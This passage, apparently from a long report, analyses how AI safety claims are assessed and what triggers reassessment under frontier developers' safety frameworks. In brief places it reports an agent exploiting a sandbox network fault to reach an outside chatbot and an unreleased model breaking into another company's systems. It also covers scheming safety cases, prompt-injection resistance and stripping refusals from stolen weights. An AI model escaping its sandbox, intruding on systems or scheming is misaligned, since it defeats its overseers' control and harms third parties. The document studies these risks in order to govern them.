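The reasons for these edits are often missing from the record. Paixão and colleagues studied four open-source agents and traced the edits to 496 sets of code changes. Only 48% of these sets directly explained why the instructions had changed, and just 13 sets gave safety or security as a reason. Of the 24 that altered rules on permissions or risky operations and gave a reason, only two mentioned safety. An engineer who later wants to delete such a rule may be unable to tell whether it protects users or works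 around a fault in an older model.

Chat products change less often, at least in public. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared Anthropic's published system prompts, including 12 dated versions for its Sonnet models and 9 for Opus. The average revision added and removed about 1,300 to 1,400 words in total, while recent prompts averaged about 3,000 words. Many revisions accompanied a new model, so comparing the product before and after mixes the effects of the prompt with those of the weights. Other revisions changed the prompt of an existing model. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) notes that Anthropic revised Haiku 4.5's prompt three months after release and Opus 4's prompt twice.

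The published record is also incomplete. Anthropic's *System prompts* page gives one version of the core prompt for each current model, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic does not publish the versions used in other chats or the prompts for Claude Code. Patsakis and colleagues were able to compare a published prompt with a leaked one for the same model in five cases. The leaked text was on average 6.6 times as long, mostly because of instructions about tools.

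### What case reports leave out

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these incidents, because companies rarely write up harmless changes and cannot write up harm that nobody noticed. Hundreds of releases changed the text that the five coding agents sent to their models, and only a few led to a public explanation.

Testing every release in a series avoids this selection. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 consecutive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, with one fixed model on 50 repair tasks, running each task twice per release. The success rate did not improve significantly, while the later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. Every case of degradation they documented had passed the project's automated checks. However, 50 tasks are too few to reveal small losses, and the experiment did not measure safety.

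Public incidents also over-represent failures that users can see. One user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that people notice a drop in quality when they work with the agent directly, but in an automated process it may surface only several tasks later. Gradual effects on users are even harder to notice. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) reports that the new prompt omits an earlier instruction not to encourage over-reliance or ask people to keep talking. Training may have made the instruction unnecessary, as Breunig thinks it has for many older ones. If it has not, some users might come to depend on Claude a little more, and few would have reason to report a fault.

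## What exactly should be assessed?

What should be assessed depends on the claim the assessment has to support. To show that a model could not help anyone break into a power station's network, an assessor has to consider every way people might set the model up. To show that a shop's assistant rarely pays a refund it shouldn't, an assessor has to test that assistant with its own prompt, tools and permissions. Specialists have proposed assessing four items: the weights, the model under the strongest available elicitation, the deployed system, and a component with stated assumptions about its use.

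### The weights

Every product built on a model shares its weights, and an attacker can remove almost everything else. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who steals the weights can run them without the developer's safeguards. Any protection that remains after the theft has to come from training.

Training can make that protection more durable. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports that models keep safe behaviour better through later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) if they learn it during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, rather than only afterwards. It also describes transferring some of this durability to a standard model with 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. However, a thief can still remove the behaviour with enough further training.

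Some findings about weights also carry over from one product to another. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) notes that two products using the same pre-trained model can share security assumptions about it, because those assumptions concern how the producer made the model. If the producer protected the training data from tampering, that holds for both products. The damage from a wrong assumption still differs between them.

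Weights do nothing until software runs them, so every behavioural test of the weights also tests a particular configuration. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) treats deployed behaviour as a function of the weights, the scaffolding and the context of use. It gives a hypothetical example of two clinical assistants with identical weights. One answers a question about a drug interaction immediately, while the other has a scaffold that makes it ask about medical history, medications and allergies first. A hospital could not determine which behaviour its doctors would get by measuring the weights alone.

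### The model at its strongest

Assessors of dangerous capabilities search for the configuration in which the model performs best. Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the standard form of the argument. The developer claims that its AI could not cause unacceptable outcomes in any realistic deployment, even with its weights published and every restriction removed. The model must fail the relevant tests even after fine-tuning on them, and must remain unable to cause such outcomes however it is modified during the deployment period.

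Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through such an argument for hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start with a scenario that names an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, the model helps a person without technical expertise to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. They recommend testing the easiest harmful scenarios, since a model that fails at those will probably fail at harder ones. Evaluators then test the model with exercises in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and compare its scores with those of people at different skill levels.

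The evaluators also have to show that they got the model's best performance. When the assessment covers the most capable attackers, this means refining prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning over several rounds until the gains become small. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public leaderboards for AI agents to learn which techniques work best.

If the argument succeeds, it covers every product built on the model, including those not yet designed. But the search can miss a better configuration, so OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound. Goemans and colleagues assume several claims of completeness without supporting them, and suggest that this uncertainty may be the central difficulty for frontier AI safety cases.

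The argument also fails once a model has the capability in question. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a safety case about scheming, where an AI secretly works against its developers. One part of the case is that the model lacks either the stealth of the most skilled humans or a basic awareness of its situation. The paper predicts that any future version of the safety case will drop that part, presumably because newer models will have both.

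A developer in that position needs a different claim, and Goemans and colleagues describe two: that safeguards prevent the system from causing the harm, or that the system could cause it but consistently behaves well. Either claim needs its own kind of evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of a claim that a system cannot cause serious harm however people modify it, and supports the claim with the system's refusals in tested scenarios. Those refusals show how the system behaved in the tests, but they can't establish that it is unable to cause harm, because someone with the weights may be able to train the refusals away.

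### The deployed system

The best-known case against judging models in isolation is *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that, with a few exceptions, safety questions can't be answered without specifying the context of use. For example, a phishing email may only mention a deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The harmful part is the attachment, which isn't part of the model's input or output. Since the text could also appear in a legitimate email, a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write ordinary ones too. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites.

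Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they apply the argument less strongly to accidents and bias. They also make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They withdrew an earlier exception for intimate images made without the subject's consent, because a model cannot tell whether the subject has consented.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. This point is about where to put safety measures, which is a narrower question than what to assess. A developer who fixes a fault by retraining the model may still need to test the finished product to find out whether the fix worked. The comparison with other industries also supports some testing by the developer. Manufacturers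 have to show that aircraft and medicines are safe in ordinary use, even though criminals can misuse both.

The phishing example is weaker for today's agents than it was for the chatbots of 2024. An agent that writes the email, builds the false login page and collects the passwords has the whole scheme in its context. But a careful attacker could give each job to a separate session, so the argument still largely holds for skilled attackers.

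Narayanan and Kapoor also see a use for testing models at their strongest. They want red teams (testers who play the attacker) to build powerful attack tools around new models, so that society has early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do. They would give this work to outsiders because developers have a reason not to look for these capabilities. A developer that discovers its model can automate hacking, but cannot prevent it, would have to admit that it was releasing such a model.

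For everyday conduct, the argument for testing the whole system is much stronger. Gringras recommends evaluating the intended model, prompt and scaffold together. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested three frontier models in four scaffolds, using 180 transcripts. One scaffold included an instruction to help users check the model's answers. That scaffold raised one model's score for doing so to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's.

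An assessment has to run the configuration as well as read it. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) warn in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* that a regulator who approves a system prompt's wording certifies what the developer intended, regardless of what the system does in practice.

Assessing each deployed system is expensive, since thousands of companies may build on the same model and few of them have the staff to test it thoroughly. A good result for one product is also weak evidence about the developer's other systems. Brundage and colleagues note that developers also keep research models, previews for partners and versions fine-tuned for particular customers, and any of these may be riskier than the main product. They conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the most important level of analysis.

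### A component approved under stated assumptions

Carmakers face a similar problem when they buy parts that a supplier designed before anyone had chosen the vehicle. ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard, calls such a part a **safety element out of context**. Part 10 of the first edition covered the method (ISO, 2012). Part 10 is only guidance, and the other parts prevail wherever they conflict with it (ISO, 2018).

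*Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, by Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, explains how a supplier can develop a part without knowing the real vehicle. The supplier assumes what the part will connect to and which safety requirements it will have to meet, then develops and tests it on that basis. The integrator, the company that installs the part, checks each assumption against the actual vehicle. If one doesn't hold, an impact analysis follows. The part never counts as safe on its own, because ISO 26262 assigns safety goals to complete vehicle functions, each with at least a sensor, a controller and an actuator.

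Their example is software that automatically raises the arm of a wheel loader, a construction machine that moves earth, to a preset position. The supplier requires every buyer to set a speed limit of 20 km/h or less, and guarantees that the software will switch off above that limit. It also offers a conditional guarantee that the arm will stop within 0.04 radians (about 2 degrees) of the preset position if the angle sensor is accurate to 0.02 radians, the arm's mechanism adds an error of no more than 0.01 radians, and the stored position is correct.

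Two machines use the same software, but their makers need different evidence from the supplier. The larger machine works slowly on closed sites, where a small error in the arm's position is not a hazard, so its maker does not need the conditional guarantee. The smaller machine often works near the public, and its arm moves twice as fast. Its maker sets the speed limit at 10 km/h, fits a better sensor and adds a code that detects errors in the stored position.

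A model supplier could adopt the same method. For a customer service agent, its assumptions might look like these invented ones:

| Part | Supplier's assumption | Integrator's check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A named version at full numerical precision | Compare the version identifier that the service returns |
| Scaffold | Every model call includes the customer's full request | Inspect a sample of logged calls |
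| Tools and permissions | Ordinary software rejects any refund above £100 | Try to obtain a larger one |
| Retrieval | Staff have approved every document | Check who can add or edit documents |
| Inference budget | One attempt per request, up to 50,000 tokens | Try to exceed both limits |
| Safety filters | The supplier's filters remain on | Send test messages that they should block |
| Users and tasks | Adults asking about orders and refunds | Review a sample of real conversations |

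The supplier would attach a guarantee to these assumptions, such as a maximum rate at which the agent reveals one customer's data to another, and include the test results that support it. The car industry puts this kind of information in a safety manual. According to ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, the manual lists the constraints on using a part and the work needed to integrate it.

The table leaves out the system prompt because a prompt, unlike a sensor's accuracy, has no safe range that the supplier could state. The supplier could require a fixed template, or it could give customers acceptance tests to run with their own prompts and limit the guarantee to prompts that pass. A prompt that passes might still fail on requests the tests didn't include.

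Suppliers also have an incentive to write assumptions so narrow that hardly any customers meet them, which would leave customers responsible for almost every failure. And the method does nothing to stop attackers, because they have no reason to follow a safety manual.

### Two claims in symbols

The disagreement between these proposals becomes easier to resolve once the claims are written out. Let w be the weights, c a configuration, and R(t) the set of configurations that people can reach at time t. A claim of **inability** says that the model's score on a test of some dangerous capability stays below a threshold θ:

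capability(w, c) < θ for every c in R(t)

A claim about **conduct** concerns one deployed configuration, d. It says that a given harm occurs in no more than an acceptable share of uses, ε:

harm(w, d) ≤ ε

The supplier's guarantee is a claim about conduct that extends to a set of configurations, A, which contains everything that meets the stated assumptions:

harm(w, c) ≤ ε for every c in A

The integrator then has to show that its own configuration belongs to A.

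For the first claim, the item to assess is the model at its strongest; for the second, the deployed system; and for the third, the component with its assumptions. All three include the weights, so an assessor always needs to identify them, but none of the claims is about the weights alone.

Fine-tuning changes w, so if people can fine-tune the model, the first claim has to cover every set of weights they could realistically produce from the original.

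The same change can affect the claims differently. If a deployer replaces a tested scaffold with a weaker one, the inability claim still holds, because the model stayed below the threshold with the stronger scaffold, which people can still use. The conduct claim may fail, because the weaker scaffold might omit a safeguard or pass on incomplete information. If a third party publishes a better scaffold, R(t) grows and the inability claim may fail, even though the developer has changed nothing. The conduct claim still holds, because the deployed product behaves as it did before.

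Some evaluations have to support both kinds of claim. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires elicitation that matches both the abilities of likely attackers and the model's expected use, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A single test setup will rarely support both claims well. For example, an evaluator testing the limits of a model's hacking ability would switch off the filters, and so would learn little about how often the filtered product causes harm.

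### One model over six months

Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 60% on a hacking test, and its model scores 45% in the best configuration tested. A shop uses the same model as a customer service agent and accepts at most one wrongful refund in 2,000 sessions. These figures are invented.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, provides a useful way to calculate the second risk. He multiplies the probability of a failure by the probability that the failure leads to harm despite the system's controls, and then by the average severity of the harm. The first two factors are enough here. If the agent attempts a wrongful refund in 1 session in 500, and an approval step stops 95% of these attempts, the rate of harm is:

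1/500 × 0.05 = 1/10,000

| Month | What happens | Best known hacking score | Wrongful refunds | Inability claim | Conduct claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | The developer tests the model and the shop launches its agent | 45% | 1 in 10,000 | Supported | Holds |
| March | The shop moves to a simpler scaffold with no approval step, which would score 30% on the hacking test | 45% | 1 in 500 | Supported | Fails |
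| April | The shop restores the approval step | 45% | 1 in 10,000 | Supported | Holds |
| June | A stranger publishes a scaffold that adds 20 points to the hacking score | 65% | 1 in 10,000 | Fails | Holds |

A rule that required reassessment only when the developer changed its product would miss the failures in both March and June.

The June result also leaves open whether the inability claim was true in January. If a capable attacker could have written the new scaffold then, R(t) already included it and the claim was false from the start. If the scaffold depended on a technique discovered in May, the claim was true until May. A developer therefore has to define "reach". It could specify an attacker's skill, budget and time, and count every configuration that such an attacker could build with the techniques then known. Without such a definition, nobody can tell whether the January tests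 were thorough enough.

### Safety margins and the limits of testing

The developer in the example had a margin of 15 points between its best score and the threshold, and the new scaffold used up all of it. Sampling error made the real margin even smaller. If the test had 200 tasks, a score of 45% has a 95% interval of about 38% to 52%, which leaves only 8 points for future improvements. To allow for both a 20-point gain and sampling error, the developer would have needed a score of about 33% or lower.

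Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds for this reason, so that better elicitation after release does not immediately make the model dangerous. The EU's code also requires a safety margin, which according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin should reflect gaps and limitations in the evaluations. Choosing the margin's size is harder. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework only 25% for how it accounts for later improvements. The framework mentions a "safety buffer" but doesn't explain which improvements it allows for or how anyone forecast them. The review adds that reasoning models need particular care, because users can often raise their performance by paying for more computation.

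A large margin can also lead a developer to delay a harmless product or pay for unnecessary safeguards. A developer that allows 30 points for future scaffolds, for example, must treat a model that scores 35% as if it had reached the 60% threshold. Past results are only a rough guide to how large the margin should be, because the gains from new scaffolds have varied so much between models and tasks.

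More testing can reduce the uncertainty, but it can't remove it. If evaluators test n configurations, then:

highest capability among the n tested ≤ highest capability in R(t)

Each new test either raises the left-hand side or leaves it unchanged. No number of tests can prove that the two sides are equal, because there is no complete list of R(t) and it keeps growing.

Random sampling does not help much either. If evaluators could draw 300 scaffolds at random from R(t) and all 300 stayed below the threshold, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the scaffolds in R(t) would cross it. But an attacker will search for the scaffolds that do cross it, and needs to find only one.

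Conduct claims are easier to support with statistics because they concern typical use. If the shop reviews 6,000 representative sessions and finds no wrongful refunds, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 2,000. This conclusion holds only while the configuration and its users stay much the same.

A limit enforced by ordinary software, such as the check on the pressure vessel's settings, can also support a conduct claim, because it applies to every prompt. It can't support an inability claim, because an attacker with a separate copy of the model would leave the check out.

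### Who can keep each claim up to date?

The developer is usually best placed to maintain an inability claim for a closed model, which people can use only through the developer's service. The developer can test the model without filters, try new public scaffolds and fine-tune the weights. It also has some control over R(t), because it can limit the number of attempts, refuse fine-tuning requests or withdraw the model. But it can't see scaffolds that attackers keep private. A deployer can report unexpected abilities but rarely has the access needed to repeat the developer's tests.

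Publishing the weights greatly enlarges R(t). Anyone with suitable hardware can remove the filters, fine-tune the model and run as many attempts as they can afford. The developer cannot recall the copies, so it has to predict at release what people will be able to do with the model over the following years. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest that the safety case for an open model needs more foresight than one for a closed model. Outside researchers and government institutes can keep testing an open model, but if they find it has crossed a threshold, all anyone can do is strengthen other defences.

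Some of the added configurations may make little practical difference. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend asking how much risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already allow. By that measure, they judged in 2024 that open models added little risk in automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, but substantial risk in the creation of non-consensual intimate images. A developer that can no longer claim its model lacks a dangerous capability can therefore still argue that the release is acceptable, but it would have to update the comparison as capabilities and defences changed.

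Closed models have a smaller R(t) than open ones only while their weights are secure. If someone steals the weights, people can reach nearly the same configurations as with an open release. A developer that relies on its filters is therefore also relying on its computer security, and the safety case should cover both.

The deployer is best placed to be responsible for a conduct claim, because it chooses the prompt, tools and permissions and can observe real use. It also needs to know when the model changes, but often can't learn this from public documentation. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed documentation from seven developers and six companies that host models. None published enough information to reliably connect a safety evaluation to the model customers were using.

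A host can change a model without changing its name. Many hosts compress the weights by storing each number less precisely, which makes the model cheaper to run. Ferrara's *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* argues that assessors should treat compression as a change to the deployed system. It reports that a compressed model can pass short safety tests and still be measurably more biased in longer answers. A deployer whose contract specifies only the model's name may not learn that it needs to repeat its tests.

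Users also control some of the configuration, such as memory files and, in some products, permissions, but few can test the effects. The deployer can restrict these settings to a range it has tested, or state that its claim does not apply outside that range. For instance, if users can turn off approval for payments, a conduct claim based on sessions with approval does not cover users who turn it off.

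The supplier of a component would maintain its guarantee, and the integrator would check that the assumptions still held. This division of work is clear in principle, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no standardised method for listing an AI system's dependencies or for assigning responsibility where one company's part meets another's. The roles also overlap, since a customer that fine-tunes a model becomes partly its producer. Even in the car industry, which has established standards, *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) describes difficulties in dividing this work between carmakers, their direct suppliers and chip manufacturers.

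## Which changes do frontier developers say will trigger reassessment?

OpenAI's listed reasons for reassessing a model include significant new features and other changes in how it offers the model. Its managers judge which changes are significant. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have relied more on fixed intervals, growth in training computation and measured levels of capability. These commitments appear in the companies' frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities each developer tests for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them.

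Twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, which evaluates AI models. Nine of the frameworks covered how often to evaluate models, and seven covered how to elicit their full capabilities during testing. Magic and Naver covered only how often to evaluate, so either could meet its schedule by repeating the same weak test. Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI covered neither.

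### OpenAI's rule for changed deployments

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI collects its test results in a Capabilities Report and describes its protections against risks from these capabilities in a Safeguards Report.

Section 3.2 defines which deployments need this treatment. The framework applies to a new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, if no existing Safeguards Report addresses the corresponding risks. OpenAI gives four examples:

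- every frontier model that it plans to release;
- any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents that only its own staff use;
- a significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions that makes either report "no longer reasonably applicable";
- an incremental update or a distilled model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) with an unexpectedly significant gain in capability.

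OpenAI's examples about agents and deployment conditions can apply even when the weights stay the same. A new scaffold can turn an approved chat model into an agent that works for hours. OpenAI also mentions changes to deployment conditions such as enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant new features. Enabling fine-tuning would undermine a Safeguards Report that relies on the model's refusals.

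The rule lets OpenAI reuse some earlier work. Suppose it has already classed a model as High for cybersecurity and written a Safeguards Report. A new debugging tool then makes the model somewhat better at hacking, but still well below Critical. OpenAI could reasonably decide that the existing safeguards cover the risk. It would need to reassess them if the tool gave users a way around one.

The framework also covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The faults in Claude Code and Grok were far below that level, so a developer could follow such a framework and never review the kind of prompt edit that caused them.

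OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. The group also reviews the reports and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and can do so without the group's participation. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

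OpenAI's framework covers ordinary change control in an appendix on security. For High-capability models, it requires a formal process to authorise, document, test and approve all modifications to systems, applications and infrastructure, with records and a way to restore earlier versions. This process could stop an unapproved prompt change like the one at xAI in May 2025. However, the framework does not link the process to the Capabilities Report, so an engineer could follow it without asking whether a change had made the report out of date.

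### Why OpenAI treats one test as a lower bound

OpenAI tries to measure what the attackers in its threat scenarios could get out of a model. Its testers use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available. They adjust these methods to the access attackers will have, for example by fine-tuning a model whose weights OpenAI plans to release.

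Because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving, OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in real use. It says it will account for this uncertainty, watch for new elicitation techniques, and "reassess our evaluations as needed".

OpenAI could meet the last of these commitments by adding a new scaffold to the tests for its next model, without retesting models that people already use. The framework sets no deadline for either step. The only thing it schedules at a fixed interval is a yearly review of the framework itself.

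The principle also covers only the failure to find a model's best performance. A score can instead be too high, for example because the model found the test answers online. OpenAI had to deal with this problem when it assessed ChatGPT agent.

### ChatGPT agent, a new model with new tools

ChatGPT agent combined the abilities of two earlier products, one that did multi-step research and one that operated a remote web browser. It could also connect to outside services such as Google Drive and had a terminal with limited network access. OpenAI classed the whole launch as High for biological and chemical risk in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). The company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as a precaution.

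Here OpenAI assessed a model together with its tools, as the rule on agentic systems suggests it should. But the model was also newly trained, in the same family as OpenAI o3, so OpenAI would have had to assess it as a new frontier model whatever its tools. The case therefore can't show whether OpenAI would have reassessed o3 if the only change had been adding a terminal.

One comparison in the system card does isolate the effect of a tool. With browsing on, o3 did better on factual questions than in its own system card, which reported results without browsing. The earlier results were accurate for the configuration tested but a poor guide to how o3 performed with browsing.

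Browsing could overstate an agent's performance on reasoning tests, because the agent could look up an answer instead of working it out. Where this mattered, OpenAI plotted only results from models without browsing. Like the results of coding tests run without internet access, these may understate what the product can do in use.

The agent's safety also depended on settings outside the model's weights. At launch, OpenAI disabled memory so that attackers could not use prompt injection (instructions hidden in content such as a web page) to extract remembered data. It also restricted the terminal's network requests to downloading images and certain datasets. The model resisted 67% of the attacks in a test where it would have had to fetch sensitive information before leaking it, compared with 75% for an earlier browsing agent based on o3. These figures exclude the product's other defences, which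 include filters and requests for the user's confirmation.

OpenAI said it might revisit both restrictions. Turning memory back on would change the deployment conditions and bring back a risk identified in the system card, the leak of a user's private data. Such a leak is far less serious than severe harm, so the Preparedness Framework would not clearly require a new assessment.

### What OpenAI added in 2026

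In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. The new document has a lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

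OpenAI also has an event-based trigger for models subject to the EU's AI Act. It will carry out a risk assessment and update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples are a material change in capabilities through further training, a serious incident, and uses or integrations into OpenAI's systems that materially increase risk. Integrations are the most relevant example for tools, because connecting an unchanged model to a company's code or payment system can increase risk without making the model more capable.

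For its most capable models, OpenAI will also decide every six months whether an update is needed. It will not consider one necessary if any of these exceptions applies:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code.

The exception for unchanged capabilities would allow OpenAI to leave the report as it is at the six-monthly check, even if the model has gained riskier integrations since the last report. The event-based trigger could still apply, but only if someone had noticed the increase in risk. The exception for an upcoming model is practical when the new model replaces the old one, but harder to justify if customers keep using the old model for another year.

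OpenAI may also run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. These help it decide whether a report needs updating or the model needs more protection. They are optional, since OpenAI says only that it "may" run them.

OpenAI says it will record the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk might no longer hold. This commitment is more useful for change control, because an engineer could check each proposed change against the list if it included particular tools, time limits or scaffolds.

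*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI was also concerned that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In September, it confirmed under the existing framework that Astra had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes what the model can do "with the right tools and access", so the conclusion covers the model in a favourable configuration.

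OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, ties reviews to what a model can reach. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes three stages: research in an isolated environment, use by OpenAI's employees in their ordinary work, and release to outside users. OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before the model enters the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and the board's safety committee oversees them.

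A model that moves into internal use can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI treats this move as a major change in risk and requires a review even if nobody has retrained the model. But adding another tool without moving the model to a new stage would not trigger a stage review.

Developers can also use a more powerful configuration in research than customers get. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI combined 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Testing the public product would reveal little about what those agents could do together.

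Incidents can also lead to a review. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a fault in its isolated environment's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added blocks in two independent layers. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. That proposal concerns training, so it would not cover a later change to a finished model's scaffold.

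OpenAI publishes safety documents between major releases. Its *Safety* news page lists an October 2026 update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra. Both titles refer to models, so they don't show that a change to prompts or tools alone has led OpenAI to publish a reassessment.

### Compute and the calendar at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind began with numerical triggers. Both used effective compute, which is the computation spent on training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

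| Version | When the company evaluates or reports again |
|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | After each fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Google DeepMind 1.0, May 2024 | Aims to evaluate after each sixfold rise in effective compute, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning |
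| Google DeepMind 2.0, February 2025 | Regularly, with no fixed number |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | Adds a lower set of capability levels that trigger an assessment |

A compute trigger is easy to check, but a new scaffold can't set it off because it doesn't change the compute used to train the existing weights. Anthropic covered that gap by setting a time interval for reassessment, which in 2023 was meant to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) changed the interval to six months. The company said it used calendar time because it had no more precise measure of progress in elicitation.

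Under that 2025 version, Anthropic's testers considered the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts that a realistic attacker could use. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the model was below the threshold.

Version 3.0 reorganised the policy around Risk Reports on Anthropic's public models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says these are due every three to six months, so the policy still has a regular schedule, but it now applies to reports. The reports help with configuration control only if someone repeats the tests with current scaffolds before writing them. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that flexibility is the new policy's basic design principle, and that the change broke promises people had relied on. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the Risk Reports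 and provides for external review of them.

Google DeepMind's 2024 framework combined its evaluation intervals with a safety buffer, so that a model would trigger a warning before it reached a Critical Capability Level. At these levels, a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. In version 2.0, the company dropped the numerical intervals but kept the buffer as an alert threshold that it could adjust if progress sped up. It also aimed to test models with suitable scaffolds, and assigned review of its response plans to internal safety and compliance councils.

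Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, adds Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger a proportionate assessment and mitigation process when a risk is significant but still below the critical level. This earlier warning leaves more margin below the critical level for later gains from scaffolding. But a capability level can trigger action only after someone has measured the model, so the company still needs a rule for when to measure again.

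### Four changes under the current wording

Suppose OpenAI offers a coding agent built on a model it has already assessed, and four things happen. The table gives one interpretation of how OpenAI's two frameworks apply to each.

| Change | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A new line in the system prompt tells the agent to ask fewer questions | Probably no review, unless a safeguard in the report depends on the prompt | Review only if the line materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risk |
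| The agent gains a terminal with internet access | Probably a review, as a significant new feature | Review if the integration materially increases risk |
| OpenAI doubles the maximum inference budget | Unclear | Unclear |
| A stranger publishes a better scaffold | No new deployment to review, but OpenAI may revise its evaluations | Review if OpenAI learns that the scaffold undermines its earlier reasoning |

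A new line in the prompt could weaken a safeguard if the Safeguards Report relies on the agent asking for approval, but it hardly matters if the report relies on ordinary software to block dangerous commands. A product manager who has never read the report would not know which case applies.

Adding a new tool, such as the terminal, is the easiest case because OpenAI lists significant new features as an example of a change that triggers reassessment. It is less clear whether this applies when a customer connects the terminal, because the example in OpenAI's 2026 framework refers to integrations into OpenAI's own systems.

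Raising the default budget within the range already tested probably needs no review, because OpenAI's testers are supposed to use the highest settings. Raising the maximum may need one, because it can take a model past a threshold even if the weights, prompt and tools are identical. For example, if a model succeeds on 5% of independent attempts, doubling them from 20 to 40 raises its chance of at least one success from 64% to 87%, which would take it past a 70% threshold. Neither framework lists a larger budget among its examples, so someone at OpenAI would have to recognise it as a significant change.

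When someone outside OpenAI publishes a new scaffold, OpenAI has changed nothing, so a rule about new or updated deployments does not cover it. The 2026 framework handles this case better because its general trigger applies to any reason to doubt the earlier conclusion. At the six-monthly check, though, OpenAI would have to decide whether the scaffold counts as a change in "the model's capabilities". If it treats capabilities as a property of the weights, it could conclude that they have not changed.

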